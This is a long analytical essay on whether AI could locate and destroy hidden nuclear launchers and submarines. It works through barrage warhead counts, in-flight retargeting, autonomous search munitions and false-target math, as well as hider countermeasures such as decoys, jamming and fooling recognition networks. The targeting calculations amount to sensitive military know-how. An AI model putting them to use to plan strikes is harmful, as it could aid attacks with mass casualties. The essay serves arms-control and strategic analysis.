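Launchers are easier targets for espionage because they spend much of their time parked. In the earlier example, a crew that chose at random among 100 hiding places escaped on 80% of satellite passes, and better prediction could not reduce that figure. But if a headquarters drew up the random list in advance, a spy who copied it would know where the launcher was going every time. If the crew instead rolled dice in the cab, there would be nothing to copy until it reported where it had gone. Long and Green also raise the possibility of hiding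 a tracking device on a launcher, which could keep reporting its position after the launcher moved. The same device on a submerged submarine could not send a radio signal out through the water.

### What AI changes

AI could remove much of the delay between intercepting a message and acting on it. By the end of 1943 the German navy was using up to 40 ciphers, and Bletchley Park had to decide which to attack first. Of the Allied messages that German codebreakers deciphered early that year, only 6–10% were ready in time to be useful. Beesly gave much of the credit for Allied success to the "genius" of a few people who could piece together scraps of information from many sources. An AI with that ability could work on every intercepted conversation at once, in any language. If it cut the delay from 48 hours to one, the area that might contain a submarine would shrink by a factor of about 2,300.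 This gain would be much larger than the gain from instant analysis in the satellite example, but it depends on the submarine having sent a message.

AI might also find weaknesses in ciphers. By Rohwer's count, the German naval Enigma had about 160 trillion possible settings, and the Germans thought that testing so many would take too long to be useful. The Allies did not have to test them all, because Polish mathematicians had figured out how the army and air force machines worked, a German traitor had sold documents to the French, and German operators made mistakes. A huge number of possible settings does not by itself make a modern cipher safe from a more intelligent codebreaker.

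No codebreaker, however intelligent, can read a message encrypted with a one-time pad, which combines the message with a random key that is at least as long and never reused. Shannon proved that intercepting such a message reveals nothing about its content except its maximum length. The British used one-time pads to protect reports based on their own codebreaking. Producing and distributing so much key is impractical for a busy navy, but a missile force that sends few messages could manage it. An attacker would then have to steal the key, and Walker's case shows that this is possible.

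Public data is another source. In January 2025 the French newspaper Le Monde reported that crew members at France's missile-submarine base had recorded their runs on the fitness app Strava, and that gaps in these records revealed roughly when submarines had been on patrol. An AI could combine thousands of such records with port photographs, supply contracts and job advertisements. It would probably learn a good deal about schedules and maintenance, but a submarine that is out of contact produces no new public data.

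AI systems are also getting better at breaking into computers, though success against simulated targets does not show how a model would fare against a nuclear command's defences. Better hacking would not necessarily let AI find every submarine, because a submarine's position may not be stored on a network an attacker can reach, or on any computer ashore. Goldstein and Salib point out that nuclear weapons are not networked and that the United States guards their locations closely.

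Spies can still steal secrets that are kept off the network, however. Walker photographed paper documents, and at one base he had to get them past several checkpoints guarded by Marines. Both he and Pelton were short of money when they first approached the Soviet embassy. An AI that could identify such people among those with access to secrets would help a foreign spy service, though it would also help the security officers trying to stop it.

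An attacker might not need to find the weapons if it could stop the order to fire them. Goldstein and Salib suggest that AI might attack the systems that transmit launch orders. One source cited by Long and Green claims that the United States once found a flaw that would have let it block orders from the Soviet high command to its missile forces, submarines and aircraft. The Soviet Union apparently fixed the flaw later. Even a successful attack might not prevent every launch. British missile submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister telling the captain what to do if a nuclear attack has destroyed the government. An attacker would also be risking its cities by relying on a flaw that it could not fully test beforehand and that the adversary might have repaired without its knowledge.

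## Getting weapons to targets that move, including munitions that search

Finding a mobile launcher helps an attacker only if a weapon arrives before the launcher moves out of reach. Fetter and Sankaran put the flight time of long-range ballistic missiles at 20 to 40 minutes, and note that cruise missiles would take hours to reach nuclear targets inside Russia or China. pimpale thinks an attacker could cut the flight time to under 10 minutes by firing from submarines near the coast or from orbit.

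Flight time matters little if the launcher stays where it is. Glaser and Fetter (2016) judged that the United States could easily destroy a launcher that stood still for more than 30 minutes after a sensor located it. China had about 25 DF-31A missiles at the time, and 25 accurate weapons, nuclear or conventional, might have destroyed them all while the launchers were stationary. If the launchers were driving along roads, they thought it would take 100 to 300 nuclear weapons.

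### Covering everywhere a launcher could be

A barrage is an attack with enough nuclear warheads to cover the whole area that a target could have reached. Its size depends on the lethal radius, the distance at which one explosion destroys the target. For the 100-kiloton warhead in Li's model it is 2.875 kilometres. Circles must overlap to leave no gaps, so Li counts only the square that fits inside each circle, which has an area of 2r², or 16.5 square kilometres. If the launcher moves at speed u and the data age is T, the attacker needs

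n = πu²T² ÷ 2r²

warheads. Doubling the data age therefore quadruples the number of warheads. If the launcher keeps to roads, the attacker has to cover only those, and on a single road the number merely doubles. The table gives rough numbers for one launcher at 40 kilometres an hour.

| Data age | Launcher can go anywhere | China's average road density | One road, either direction |
|---|---|---|---|
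| 70 min | 410 | 200 | 16 |
| 40 min | 135 | 66 | 9 |
| 20 min | 34 | 17 | 5 |
| 14 min | 17 | 8 | 3 |

In the earlier satellite example, instant analysis cut the age of the data from 70 minutes to 40. This would save the attacker about 275 warheads against a launcher that can go anywhere, but only seven against a launcher confined to a single road.

Glaser and Fetter estimated that a few to a dozen warheads would destroy a DF-31A launcher, because they expected a vehicle that large to keep to paved roads and have few chances to turn. Fetter and Sankaran later added that it would take at least several dozen if the launcher had a choice of roads or could leave the road after a warning. The difference matters more now that China has more launchers. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Chinese nuclear weapons 2025* (2025), China had 124 launchers, of which 24 were for the DF-31A,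 72 for the newer DF-31AG and 28 for the DF-41. A barrage against all of them would take about 500 to 1,500 warheads at 4 to 12 per launcher, and nearly 4,500 at 36 per launcher, which is more than twice the deployed strategic force of the United States.

Intelligence can directly replace weapons here, because a program that correctly ruled out half the roads would halve the barrage. Such a program could also help the attacker choose targets that do not move. Glaser and Fetter suggest destroying the tunnels, bridges and narrow passes that launchers must use to leave their garrisons, or that trucks and trains must use to bring them warheads. This works only if the attacker strikes before the launchers have left.

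Larger warheads also cover more ground. The lethal radius of a blast grows with the cube root of the yield, so a 455-kiloton American warhead covers about 2.7 times as much ground as a 100-kiloton one. pimpale argues that better guidance would let an attacker use very small warheads and reduce civilian deaths from millions to tens of thousands. But a 1-kiloton warhead has a lethal radius of only about 620 metres, and the attacker would need more than 20 of them to cover the same area as one 100-kiloton warhead. Small warheads are therefore practical only against launchers that are parked or that the attacker located very recently.

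If the attacker knows only the region in which a launcher operates, a barrage is impractical. Covering 200,000 square kilometres would take about 12,000 warheads of 100 kilotons each, roughly the number of nuclear weapons in the world. This supports the conclusion of *The ICBM Basing Question* (Hobson, 1991) that mobile missiles are a stable deterrent if a state spreads them at random over large areas of land.

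### Correcting the aim in flight

An attacker could save most of these warheads by sending each missile updates on the launcher's position during flight. One 100-kiloton warhead is enough if the launcher cannot leave the lethal radius between the last update and the explosion. For a launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour, the last update can come up to 4.3 minutes before the explosion. Without updates, the attacker would need 76 missiles with a flight time of 30 minutes to cover the area the same launcher could reach in open country.

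The United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive such updates because, Fetter and Sankaran explain, an adversary might interfere with the messages or even divert the warhead. A ballistic missile also releases its warheads about 10 minutes after launch, and they cannot steer after that. Even if the missile could receive updates until then, a warhead on a 30-minute flight would still travel for 20 minutes towards a fixed point, so the barrage would shrink only from 76 warheads to 34.

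The United States developed warheads that can steer in the 1970s and put one on its Pershing II missile in the mid-1980s. According to Fetter and Sankaran, such a warhead can shift its course by hundreds of kilometres in the last minute of flight, far more than a truck can drive in half an hour. Hypersonic glide vehicles, which are lifted to the edge of space by a missile and then glide through the atmosphere, can turn earlier in flight. They are only slightly faster than ordinary warheads, taking 19 minutes instead of 25 to cover 6,000 kilometres. An ordinary warhead on a flatter path would arrive two to four minutes before them.

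The physics of steering allows in-flight retargeting, but an attacker would also need a sensor that still had the launcher in view minutes before impact, a radio link that worked under attack, and enough new missiles. AI could help design the link, and good cryptography already makes forged orders very hard to produce. Jamming is harder to rule out, though it might only leave the missile heading for its previous aim point. A government would still have to accept the risk of letting radio messages redirect its nuclear weapons, and then spend years replacing the missiles it has.

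### The same calculation for a submarine

In 1955 the US Navy exploded a 30-kiloton nuclear charge deep in the Pacific near unmanned hulls built to resemble submarines. Engineers later estimated that such a charge would destroy a hull 76 metres down from about 2.1 kilometres away, but would have to be within about 1.4 kilometres to destroy one 21 metres down. With the larger radius, each charge usefully covers about 9 square kilometres.

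A submarine is much harder to find than a launcher, but it is easier to hit soon after it is found, because it moves more slowly on patrol and the barrage can be much smaller. If the submarine moves at 10 kilometres an hour and its last known position is 30 minutes old, the barrage takes about nine charges, compared with 76 for the launcher. It takes 35 after an hour and about 3,500 after ten hours. If the submarine could be anywhere in 10 million square kilometres of ocean, the barrage takes more than a million.

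The attacker would still need suitable weapons. Existing missile warheads explode in the air or at the surface, and the United States retired its last nuclear depth bombs in the early 1990s. Modern hulls may also be stronger than those of 1955. An attack submarine already following the target has a better option, which is to fire a torpedo that homes in on the target's sound.

Acoustic homing torpedoes were early examples of weapons that help find their own targets. From 1943, Allied aircraft dropped the American Mark 24 where a U-boat had just dived. The torpedo circled, detected the sound of the propellers and steered towards it, so the aircrew did not need to know exactly where the U-boat was. Aircraft dropped about 200 of them on submarines and sank 37.

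### Weapons that look for their own targets

A search munition flies over an area, looks for a target by itself and attacks what it identifies. It goes further than in-flight retargeting because its own sensor supplies the last targeting update seconds before impact.

The best-known design for use against launchers was the US Air Force's Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), a small jet-powered weapon of the 1990s and early 2000s that could fly for about 30 minutes. A laser scanner made three-dimensional images of the ground, and a program compared them with stored models of its targets. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *LOCAAS Meets Warfighter Needs*, it was built because American commanders wanted to destroy mobile targets without knowing precisely where they were. The Federation's *Critical Targets* reports the programme's claim that one dispenser of four weapons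 could search up to 100 square nautical miles (343 square kilometres) for fleeing launchers. If each flew at about 370 kilometres an hour for half an hour, it would have searched a strip a little under half a kilometre wide.

The Air Force never put LOCAAS into service. In 2020 and 2021 it tested Golden Horde, a project in which small bombs exchanged data in flight and divided targets among themselves, but it did not field those either. Israel's Harpy, which chooses its own targets, has been in service since the 1990s. Its targets are easier to find because it homes in on the signals that air-defence radars transmit.

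The war in Ukraine has made cheap loitering weapons common, though most are less independent than LOCAAS was meant to be. Typically, a pilot picks the target on video, and software steers the weapon over the last few hundred metres, where jamming is likely to cut the link. But in 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, whose onboard computer searches for and selects targets. Russia also builds thousands of Shahed-type drones a month that fly at nearly 200 kilometres an hour and can travel well over 1,000 kilometres. So most of the components of a cheap long-range search munition exist by 2026, but nobody has publicly shown that such a weapon can recognise a nuclear launcher in the surroundings where it would normally hide.

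### How much ground a munition can search

A munition that flies at 200 kilometres an hour with a sensor sweep width of 0.5 kilometres searches 100 square kilometres an hour. With instant analysis, the launcher in the satellite example could be anywhere in 2,200 square kilometres, which would take 22 munition-hours to search. A whole deployment region of 200,000 square kilometres would take 2,000 munition-hours. A barrage of those two areas would need 135 and 12,000 nuclear warheads respectively, so search munitions look very attractive, especially since they could be conventional.

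Those figures assume perfectly spaced tracks and a launcher that has stopped. If the munitions' paths cross at random, a 90% chance of finding a stationary launcher in the smaller area takes 51 munition-hours. If the launcher keeps driving, the area it could be in grows during the search. If all the munitions arrive when the data age is 40 minutes and search for an hour, a 90% chance takes about 130 of them, by the same method used earlier for a fleeing submarine. Ten times as many arriving together could finish the search in a few minutes, before the launcher got far, so more munitions can partly make up for slow flight.

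### False targets

A munition that destroys itself when it attacks cannot go on to hit the real target if it attacks a false one first. *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis* (Jacques, 2002) shows how much this reduces its chance of success. Let α be the average number of false targets the munition would attack per square kilometre if it could keep searching after each attack. α equals the number of objects per square kilometre that might be mistaken for a target, multiplied by the chance that each one is.

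If false targets lie at random, the chance that the munition is still flying after it has searched an area a is e^(−αa). The real target is equally likely to be anywhere in the search area A, so the munition may come to it early or late. Averaging over all the possibilities gives the chance of reaching it:

P = (1 − e^(−αA)) ÷ (αA).

If the munition attacks a false target on average once per 50 square kilometres searched, α is 0.02. In a search area of 100 square kilometres, αA is 2 and P is 43%. If the munition then recognises the launcher 80% of the time and destroys it in 80% of attacks, the overall chance of success is 28%.

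Better recognition can greatly raise that chance, but only until something else limits it. The last column of the next table shows how many munitions, each able to search at most 100 square kilometres, would have to divide up the 2,200 square kilometres to have a 90% chance of reaching a stationary launcher.

| Area searched per wasted attack | Chance of reaching a launcher in 100 km² | Munitions needed for 2,200 km² |
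|---|---|---|
| 5 km² | 5% | 2,050 |
| 50 km² | 43% | 205 |
| 500 km² | 91% | 22 |
| 5,000 km² | 99% | 20 |

Improving recognition a hundredfold, from one wasted attack per 5 square kilometres searched to one per 500, reduces the number of munitions needed by about 2,000. A further tenfold improvement reduces it by only two, because the munitions now run out of flying time before they are likely to waste an attack. At the top of the table, where a munition is wasted every 5 square kilometres, a bigger fuel tank adds almost nothing, because munitions are likely to be wasted before they run out of flying time.

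The commander can also improve the munition's chance of finding a launcher without a better program, by setting the threshold well. Suppose the program from the earlier example of launchers among trucks is used where there are two trucks per square kilometre. If it mistakes one truck in 100 for a launcher, the munition has a 43% chance of reaching and recognising the launcher in 100 square kilometres. With the threshold at one truck in 1,000, the chance is 85%. At one in a million it falls to 46%, because the munition ignores more than half the launchers it sees. The best setting depends on the place. Jacques notes that a munition would make far fewer mistakes looking for a Scud launcher in the desert than for a command van near a highway intersection.

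Coordination between munitions can also help. If two follow the same path, both meet the same false targets first, and an object that fools one is more likely to fool the other. In Jacques's simulation with one wasted attack per 20 square kilometres, two munitions on the same path destroyed the target 20% of the time, while two that started from opposite ends destroyed it 26% of the time. Requiring the two on the same path to agree before attacking raised their success rate from 20% to 49%. But with one wasted attack per 200 square kilometres, requiring agreement lowered the rate from 72% to 70%, because one munition sometimes rejected a target the other had correctly identified.

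All these figures are for a single target. Jacques found that false targets do less harm when a munition can succeed by hitting any one of several targets, as it might against a column of tanks. A disarming strike has to hit each launcher, so it more closely resembles the single-target case, where false targets do more harm.

### Munitions built and munitions over the target

AI could greatly raise the recognition rate and lower the rate of wasted attacks. It might also widen the searched strip somewhat, because a better program can recognise a launcher in a blurrier image taken from farther to the side. Recognition software doesn't change the munition's speed, endurance or range, which depend on its engine, fuel and weight. It also doesn't get the munition past air defences, although a good planner might route it around some of them.

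Fewer munitions would reach the search area than a factory could build, though people who expect swarms of cheap drones to destroy hidden launchers often treat the two numbers as the same. If each munition had enough fuel to search for half an hour after it arrived, searching the region of 200,000 square kilometres would take 4,000 munitions at once, even if every launcher stood still and the tracks were perfect. Ukraine says it stopped roughly four-fifths of the long-range drones that Russia launched at it in 2025. At that loss rate, the attacker would have to launch 20,000 munitions for 4,000 to arrive.

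Time would be a bigger problem than losses. If the launchers were 1,500 kilometres inland, a munition flying from the coast at 200 kilometres an hour would take seven and a half hours to reach them. The adversary would almost certainly notice thousands of munitions crossing its territory, and it needs only minutes to fire its missiles. Flying slowly all the way might work in a long conventional war but not in a disarming strike, so something faster would have to carry the munitions most of the way.

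A ballistic missile is fast enough, but it can't carry many munitions. If one could deliver 20 munitions of LOCAAS's weight, along with the heat shields and parachutes they would need, 4,000 munitions would take 200 missiles. Covering the 500,000 square kilometres around Russia's launcher bases would take 500 missiles. The United States has about 650 long-range ballistic missiles on land and at sea, and it would also need many of them for Russia's silos. Even with conventional munitions, the attack would look no less nuclear to the country under attack. Fetter and Sankaran recall that the United States abandoned a plan to put conventional warheads on its Trident missiles because an adversary might have mistaken them for nuclear ones.

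The attacker could also place the munitions close to their targets beforehand, as Ukraine did in 2025 when it hid drones in trucks near Russian bomber bases. A drone flying at 200 kilometres an hour covers 10 kilometres in three minutes. The mouse-sized drones that Aschenbrenner imagines would need a method like this, since a battery that lasted half an hour at 50 kilometres an hour would take them only 25 kilometres. Someone would have to smuggle them in and keep them charged and hidden until the attack. It would be much easier to place them near garrisons than near launchers that have already scattered.

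An attacker could avoid both the smuggling and most of the flight time by storing the munitions in orbit, which pimpale suggests might be done by disguising them as a space data centre. But satellites keep moving, and most of them would be out of range when the order came. If each could strike anywhere within the circle that one of Li's radar satellites sees, 3.6% of them would be in range of a given region at any moment. To have 200 carriers in range, the attacker would need about 5,600 in orbit. SpaceX already had more than 5,800 working Starlink satellites by April 2024, according to Fetter and Sankaran, so the number of satellites alone does not rule this out. However, a Starlink satellite weighs 260 kilograms, while a carrier's 20 munitions, at about 45 kilograms each, would weigh 900 kilograms without heat shields.

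## What the hiding side can do in return

Most of the estimates so far give the number of satellites, drones or warheads that an attacker would need against submarines and launchers that operate as they do now. But the attacker would take years to build most of that equipment, and the hiding side can use those years to change how its forces operate. In the earlier example, a crew that began choosing at random among its 100 hiding places cut the searching program's success from 80% of satellite passes to 20%. An analyst who tested the program against the crew's old habits would overestimate its success by a factor of four.

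Lin (2025), in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, thinks it absurd to expect nuclear states to do nothing while their forces become vulnerable. The hider knows its own systems better than the attacker and can stage mock attacks on them to test countermeasures. The attacker has to plan without knowing which countermeasures it will face. When radar exposed bombers, air forces flew lower, jammed the radars and dropped chaff, which creates false echoes. When missile defences appeared, designers gave missiles several warheads and decoys.

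The hiding side does not always respond in time. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that between the 1960s and the 1980s the Soviet navy was somewhat slow to change its submarines and how it used them. A fair estimate therefore has to account for what the hider could do by the date of the attack and what that would cost.

### Replies to each part of the search

Making a submarine 6 dB quieter cancels a 6 dB gain from better processing, which in the earlier sonar example raises the number of fixed sensors from 8,000 back to 32,000. Quieter machinery takes decades to reach a whole fleet, and if Clark is right about the physical limits, little more quieting is possible. But a captain can immediately slow down or use more of the sea. Fetter and Sankaran cite an estimate that American missile submarines can reach targets in Russia from almost 300 million square kilometres of ocean, 30 times the area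 in the earlier examples. They calculate that even with a sensor that detected submarines 5 kilometres away, scanning all of it once a day would take 10,000 drone aircraft or 100,000 underwater drones. Russian and Chinese submarines that stay in home waters for protection give up most of this advantage.

Launchers can avoid coverage by using tunnels and moving between satellite passes. Lalwani suggested to 80,000 Hours that a state could also hang netting over its roads, so that a launcher could change hiding places without waiting for a gap in coverage. Buff similarly proposes large awnings at ports, so that an attacker could not see which submarine had left.

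The hider can also attack the sensors. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) describes three workshops that the think tank RAND held in 2017 with AI researchers and nuclear specialists. When asked how they would thwart an AI that tracked their forces, participants suggested attacking its sensors and communications instead of the AI itself. By the earlier random-timing estimate, destroying 50 of 100 radar satellites would give launchers about three 15-minute gaps a day instead of one every two weeks. But if the attacker had 1,000 satellites, the hider would have to destroy 950 of them to get the same gaps. Attacking satellites is also provocative, so a state might do it in a war but probably not in peacetime. Jamming is less drastic, and a jammer on the ground has an advantage because its signal only has to reach the satellite, while the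 radar's signal has to travel to the ground and back. But a jammer draws attention to the area around it, so the hider has to jam empty areas too.

The hiding side can mislead the searcher with false information. Fetter and Sankaran think a state could cheaply deploy hundreds of decoy transmitters for every real one, and that generative AI could supply messages that are hard to tell from authentic ones. Geist and Lohn add that a state could mislead an AI during training by tampering with its data or by behaving in ways that set a false precedent. Suppose the launcher crew uses the same 20 hiding places in every exercise and the other 80 in a war. A program that relied on this pattern would never find the launcher. A wary searcher can protect itself by checking places at random, which brings its chance of finding the launcher back to 20%.

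| Reply | What it attacks | What the hider must know | Need for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quieter or slower submarines | Signal | That the attacker is listening | None |
| Larger patrol areas, random routes | Coverage and prediction | Nothing about the sensor | None |
| Decoys and camouflage | Identification | Which features the attacker checks | None for simple versions |
| Tunnels, netting, moving in gaps | Coverage | Satellite orbits, for moving in gaps | None |
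| Jamming, attacks on satellites | Sensors | Frequencies or orbits | None |
| False radio traffic, planted data | Inference | What the attacker collects | Helps to make many convincing fakes |

Most of these countermeasures need no AI, so a state that is behind in AI can still use them. But some carry risks. Driving launchers at 60 kilometres an hour instead of 40 more than doubles the area an attacker must cover, but Winter-Levy warned that faster driving makes accidents more likely. Cutting radio contact and letting junior commanders decide when to fire also make accidents more likely.

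Some sensors are much harder to counter than others, so each pairing of sensor and countermeasure needs its own calculation. Magnetic detection can probably be countered cheaply, since Fetter and Sankaran suggest that each submarine could release hundreds or thousands of cheap magnetic decoys. They think gravity sensors would be very difficult to counter, but these would detect a missile submarine at a few hundred metres at best.

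### Ten decoys for every launcher

Suppose a state has 100 launchers and builds ten decoys for each. If an attacker cannot tell them apart and needs one weapon per object, it needs 1,100 weapons instead of 100. A barrage would grow by the same factor, so the earlier estimate of 500 to 1,500 warheads for China's 124 launchers would become about 5,500 to 16,000. The world has only about 12,000 warheads. The decoys would have to stay far from the launchers and from one another, or one warhead could destroy several of them.

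An attacker who can partly tell them apart needs far fewer weapons. Let p be the share of launchers that a program recognises and f the share of decoys that it mistakes for launchers. With D decoys per launcher, the attacker needs

p + D × f

weapons per launcher. If the program recognised every launcher and rejected half the decoys, the number would fall from 11 to 6. If it rejected 90% of the decoys, the number would be 2.

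In practice, a program set to reject more decoys also misses more launchers, as in the earlier example with trucks. The next table again assumes that the program's scores for launchers and decoys follow bell curves, with centers two standard deviations apart for good decoys and four for poor ones.

| Launchers attacked, out of 100 | Weapons against good decoys | Weapons against poor decoys |
|---|---|---|
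| 100 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| 99 | 727 | 146 |
| 95 | 456 | 104 |
| 80 | 203 | 81 |
| 50 | 73 | 50 |

Decoys therefore protect much better against a complete disarming strike than against a partial one. An attacker facing good decoys needs 203 weapons if it is willing to leave 20 launchers untouched, but 727 if it will leave only one.

The hider can bring the two curves closer together by improving the decoys or by disguising the launchers. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile intercontinental missile carried in a vehicle that looked like an ordinary articulated lorry. According to Fetter and Sankaran, the vehicle would have weighed about as much as a loaded commercial lorry, and analysts could not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of lorries on Soviet roads, even with the sharpest satellite images. A state that disguises its launchers this way doesn't have to build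 decoys, because ordinary lorries serve as decoys, but it needs a small missile. China's DF-31 launcher is too heavy to pass for an ordinary lorry.

### Deceiving a recognition program

The hider can also try to fool the attacker's neural networks. Researchers have found that tiny, carefully chosen changes to an image can make a network misclassify it, even when a person sees no difference. They have also altered real stop signs so that self-driving car software misread them. Fetter and Sankaran stress that an image made to fool one network often fools others. A hider could therefore train a substitute for the attacker's program and test patterns of paint or panels on it, without stealing the original.

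Deceiving a satellite network is much harder than altering one picture, because the disguise has to work from many angles and against both cameras and radar. Designers of recognition programs also keep proposing defences, although in 2020 one group of researchers defeated 13 of them. Fetter and Sankaran conclude that nobody has found a defence or an attack that always works.

Programs also fail without any deliberate deception. The US Air Force trained an experimental program to recognise a missile seen at a slant, then tested it on several missiles seen from almost overhead. The program was right about 25% of the time but reported a success rate of 90%. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi missiles broke up as they fell, and the debris confused the American Patriot missile defence system. Engineers had to make 11 changes to its software before it worked against these missiles. An attacker would have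 no time for such repairs during a disarming strike. The hider might also save its best countermeasures for a war, so that the attacker's program would never have encountered them.

At the RAND workshops, Geist and Lohn found three camps. The "Complacents" expected even advanced AI to lack the data for tasks such as tracking launchers. The "Alarmists" feared that AI would upset the nuclear balance, even if it only seemed able to find the weapons. The "Subversionists" thought an adversary could trick the AI. In one workshop, a group of mostly nuclear specialists concluded that AI could track hidden forces. A second group disagreed, arguing that most machine-learning methods are inherently possible to fool. That group included a prominent expert on generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to make fakes that another cannot detect. Geist and Lohn point out that a state confident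 of deceiving the searcher might feel secure again.

### Whether AI thickens the fog of war

Geist and Blumenthal (2019) wrote in *Military Deception* that technologies of misdirection appeared to be winning. In his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, Geist describes "fog-of-war machines". Karadeniz (2025), in a review also titled *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, explains that these are whole systems of deception that combine AI-made fakes, false signals and tricks against radar. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* describes a version from a later RAND report, in which software directs swarms of autonomous decoys.

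According to Lin, Geist argues that more data will not remove the searcher's uncertainty, partly because some of the data may be false. The searcher needs a theory of which data to ignore, but cannot derive it from the data, because any data used to build it might also be false.

Suppose a launcher is in one of two valleys, and each report of its location is right 60% of the time. If the errors are independent, the majority of 100 reports will be right about 97% of the time, so more data helps. But if the hider plants enough false reports that each one is right only half the time, a million reports are no more useful than one. The hider can also coordinate the lies, so that a false radio message, a decoy and a set of tyre tracks all point to the same valley. AI might be good at coordinating thousands of such lies.

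Geist's other reason is that the computation becomes impossible. If 20 sightings may each be real or false, there are about a million combinations to consider, and another 20 sightings multiply that number by a million. Lin notes that the theory proves only that the worst cases are intractable, and a commander may never face one. Lin also notes that an approximate answer may be good enough and far quicker to compute. A strike plan that used 10% more warheads than the best possible plan could still succeed. Geist's argument about false data seems stronger, because faster computers and better methods cannot make a false report true.

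### Similar AI on both sides, or a large lead

When both sides have similar AI, the hider has the easier task because it knows where its launchers are and can test its decoys against programs much like the attacker's. Lin reports that Geist expects AI to be most useful to the hider, in developing countermeasures. Fetter and Sankaran think no state is likely to gain a lasting advantage over technologically advanced rivals.

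A large lead would make the hider's tests unreliable. A decoy might fool every program the hider has and still fail against one that detects how deeply its wheels sink into a track, or how its guards behave. Suppose there are ten such features, and a decoy has an independent 90% chance of imitating each one well enough. Only about 35% of decoys would pass on all ten, so about 350 of the 1,000 decoys in the earlier example would remain convincing, and the number of weapons needed would fall from 1,100 to about 450. Even the Subversionists at the RAND workshops expected a superintelligence to resist being tricked.

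The hider may not know what to disguise. Most of the countermeasures Buff lists, including jamming, false signals and stealthier materials, depend on knowing how the sensor works, and he accepts that an adversary might keep a new sensor secret. The German navy kept using Enigma for years because it did not know that its messages were revealing its U-boats' positions.

Some replies would work even against a far more intelligent searcher. If a crew chooses its moves by rolling dice, the searcher can't predict them, and satellite cameras and radar can't detect a launcher inside a tunnel. A state could also use real launchers as decoys, each carrying a dummy missile of the right weight. In 1979 the Carter administration planned to move 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters, using dummies to hide which shelters held missiles. Unless an attacker found some trace that the dummies failed to copy,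 it would have had to target every shelter, using 23 warheads for each missile, however well it analysed its photographs. The Reagan administration dropped the plan in 1981.

If a rival suddenly gained a large lead, the threatened state would have time only for the quickest countermeasures. Within hours or days, it could scatter its launchers, move them at random, restrict their radio traffic and send more submarines to sea, but digging tunnels and building quieter submarines would take years. It would also need some warning, and there might be none if the lead came from a breakthrough in analysing existing data. A state would have to keep its forces dispersed all the time to guard against such a surprise.

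## Skill, numbers and knowledge in past wars

Armies have been hiding from better weapons for more than a century, so past wars offer a check on the calculations so far. By 1917, artillery and machine guns could kill almost anyone in the open. Soldiers responded by spreading out, advancing in small groups from one piece of cover to the next, and using their own guns to keep the enemy under cover while they moved. In *Military Power* (2004), the American political scientist Stephen Biddle calls these methods the "modern system" and argues that the outcomes of land battles since then have depended mainly on how well each side has mastered them.

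### Numbers, weapons and skill

According to the Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016), Biddle sorted earlier explanations of victory into those based on numbers, technology and force employment. Force employment is how well a military uses what it has, through tactics, training, planning and coordination. AI could improve all of these without new weapons, so Biddle's evidence is directly relevant to how much such improvements would help.

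Suppose a weapon destroys 45% of the vehicles that an army leaves exposed and 10% of those it conceals. A careless army that exposes 80% of its vehicles loses 38% of them, and a careful one that exposes 10% loses 13.5%. If a better weapon destroys 90% of exposed vehicles but still only 10% of concealed ones, the careless army's losses rise to 74% and the careful one's to 18%. Biddle thinks something like this has happened since 1918. In his view, far deadlier weapons have widened the gap between armies that can hide and those that can't, but have changed battles between two skilful armies little.

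He tested the theory on three cases, choosing battles that seemed to favour the rival explanations, according to Ashbrook Center's *Transformation*, a review of the book. In March 1918 the Germans broke through the British lines on the Somme, at a time when the available weapons seemed to favour the defender. In July 1944 the British attacked near Caen with far more tanks and aircraft than the Germans had, and failed to break out. The third case was the 1991 Gulf War, whose outcome most people explain by American technology.

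For the second test, Biddle used databases of past wars and battles. He found that the usual measures of military strength predict the winner hardly better than a coin toss. This counts against theories based on numbers or technology, but it supports his own only indirectly, because the databases record troops and casualties, not how well soldiers used cover.

The third test was a computer simulation of a tank battle in the Iraqi desert in February 1991, in which American cavalry destroyed dozens of Iraqi tanks and lost almost nothing. The Iraqis had piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them in. The piles showed the Americans where the tanks were and did not stop modern shells. The Iraqis had also not posted lookouts far enough forward. Biddle reran the battle without some of the American technology, and again without the Iraqi mistakes. American losses stayed very low only when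 the Americans had their technology and the Iraqis made their mistakes. Skill and technology therefore multiplied each other's effects, much as the steps of a kill chain do.

The Ashbrook Center's reviewer judged that Biddle's theory did better than its rivals in all three tests. Kugler's 2005 review of *Military Power* describes a more modest claim, that force employment matters as much as numbers and technology.

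The historian Lawrence Freedman asked whether Biddle had a theory of war or only of battle. Michael Horowitz and Stephen Rosen questioned whether a pattern from the twentieth century would hold after a real revolution in technology. The argument also risks circularity, because an analyst who knows who won may judge the winner more skilful.

Biddle accepts that his book covers only conventional land warfare, not guerrilla or nuclear conflict. To avoid circularity, he defines skill by things an observer can check without knowing the result, such as how deep the defences are and how many troops a commander holds in reserve. On technology, he could point to a battle in Afghanistan in March 2002. By his account, American forces had watched a valley of about 10 by 10 kilometres with drones, aircraft and satellites before the attack, but had detected fewer than half of the al-Qaeda positions that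 soldiers later found on foot.

That answer is good evidence about the sensors of 2002 but much weaker evidence about sensors a superintelligence might design. Biddle's results also concern battles in which an army can win while much of the enemy force survives. They still suggest that an AI that only improved planning would help a well-equipped attacker a great deal if its planning had been poor, and rather less if it had been good. The side hiding its forces could use the same help to conceal them better.

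### Crete, where the defender knew the plan

The historian John Keegan thought codebreaking was secondary in the Battle of the Atlantic, and in *Intelligence in War* (2003) he argued that intelligence is secondary in war more generally. One of his examples is the German airborne invasion of Crete in May 1941. General Bernard Freyberg had about 40,000 British, Australian, New Zealand and Greek troops there, and Bletchley Park had deciphered much of the German plan. Freyberg knew roughly when the paratroopers would come and that they would aim for the airfields.

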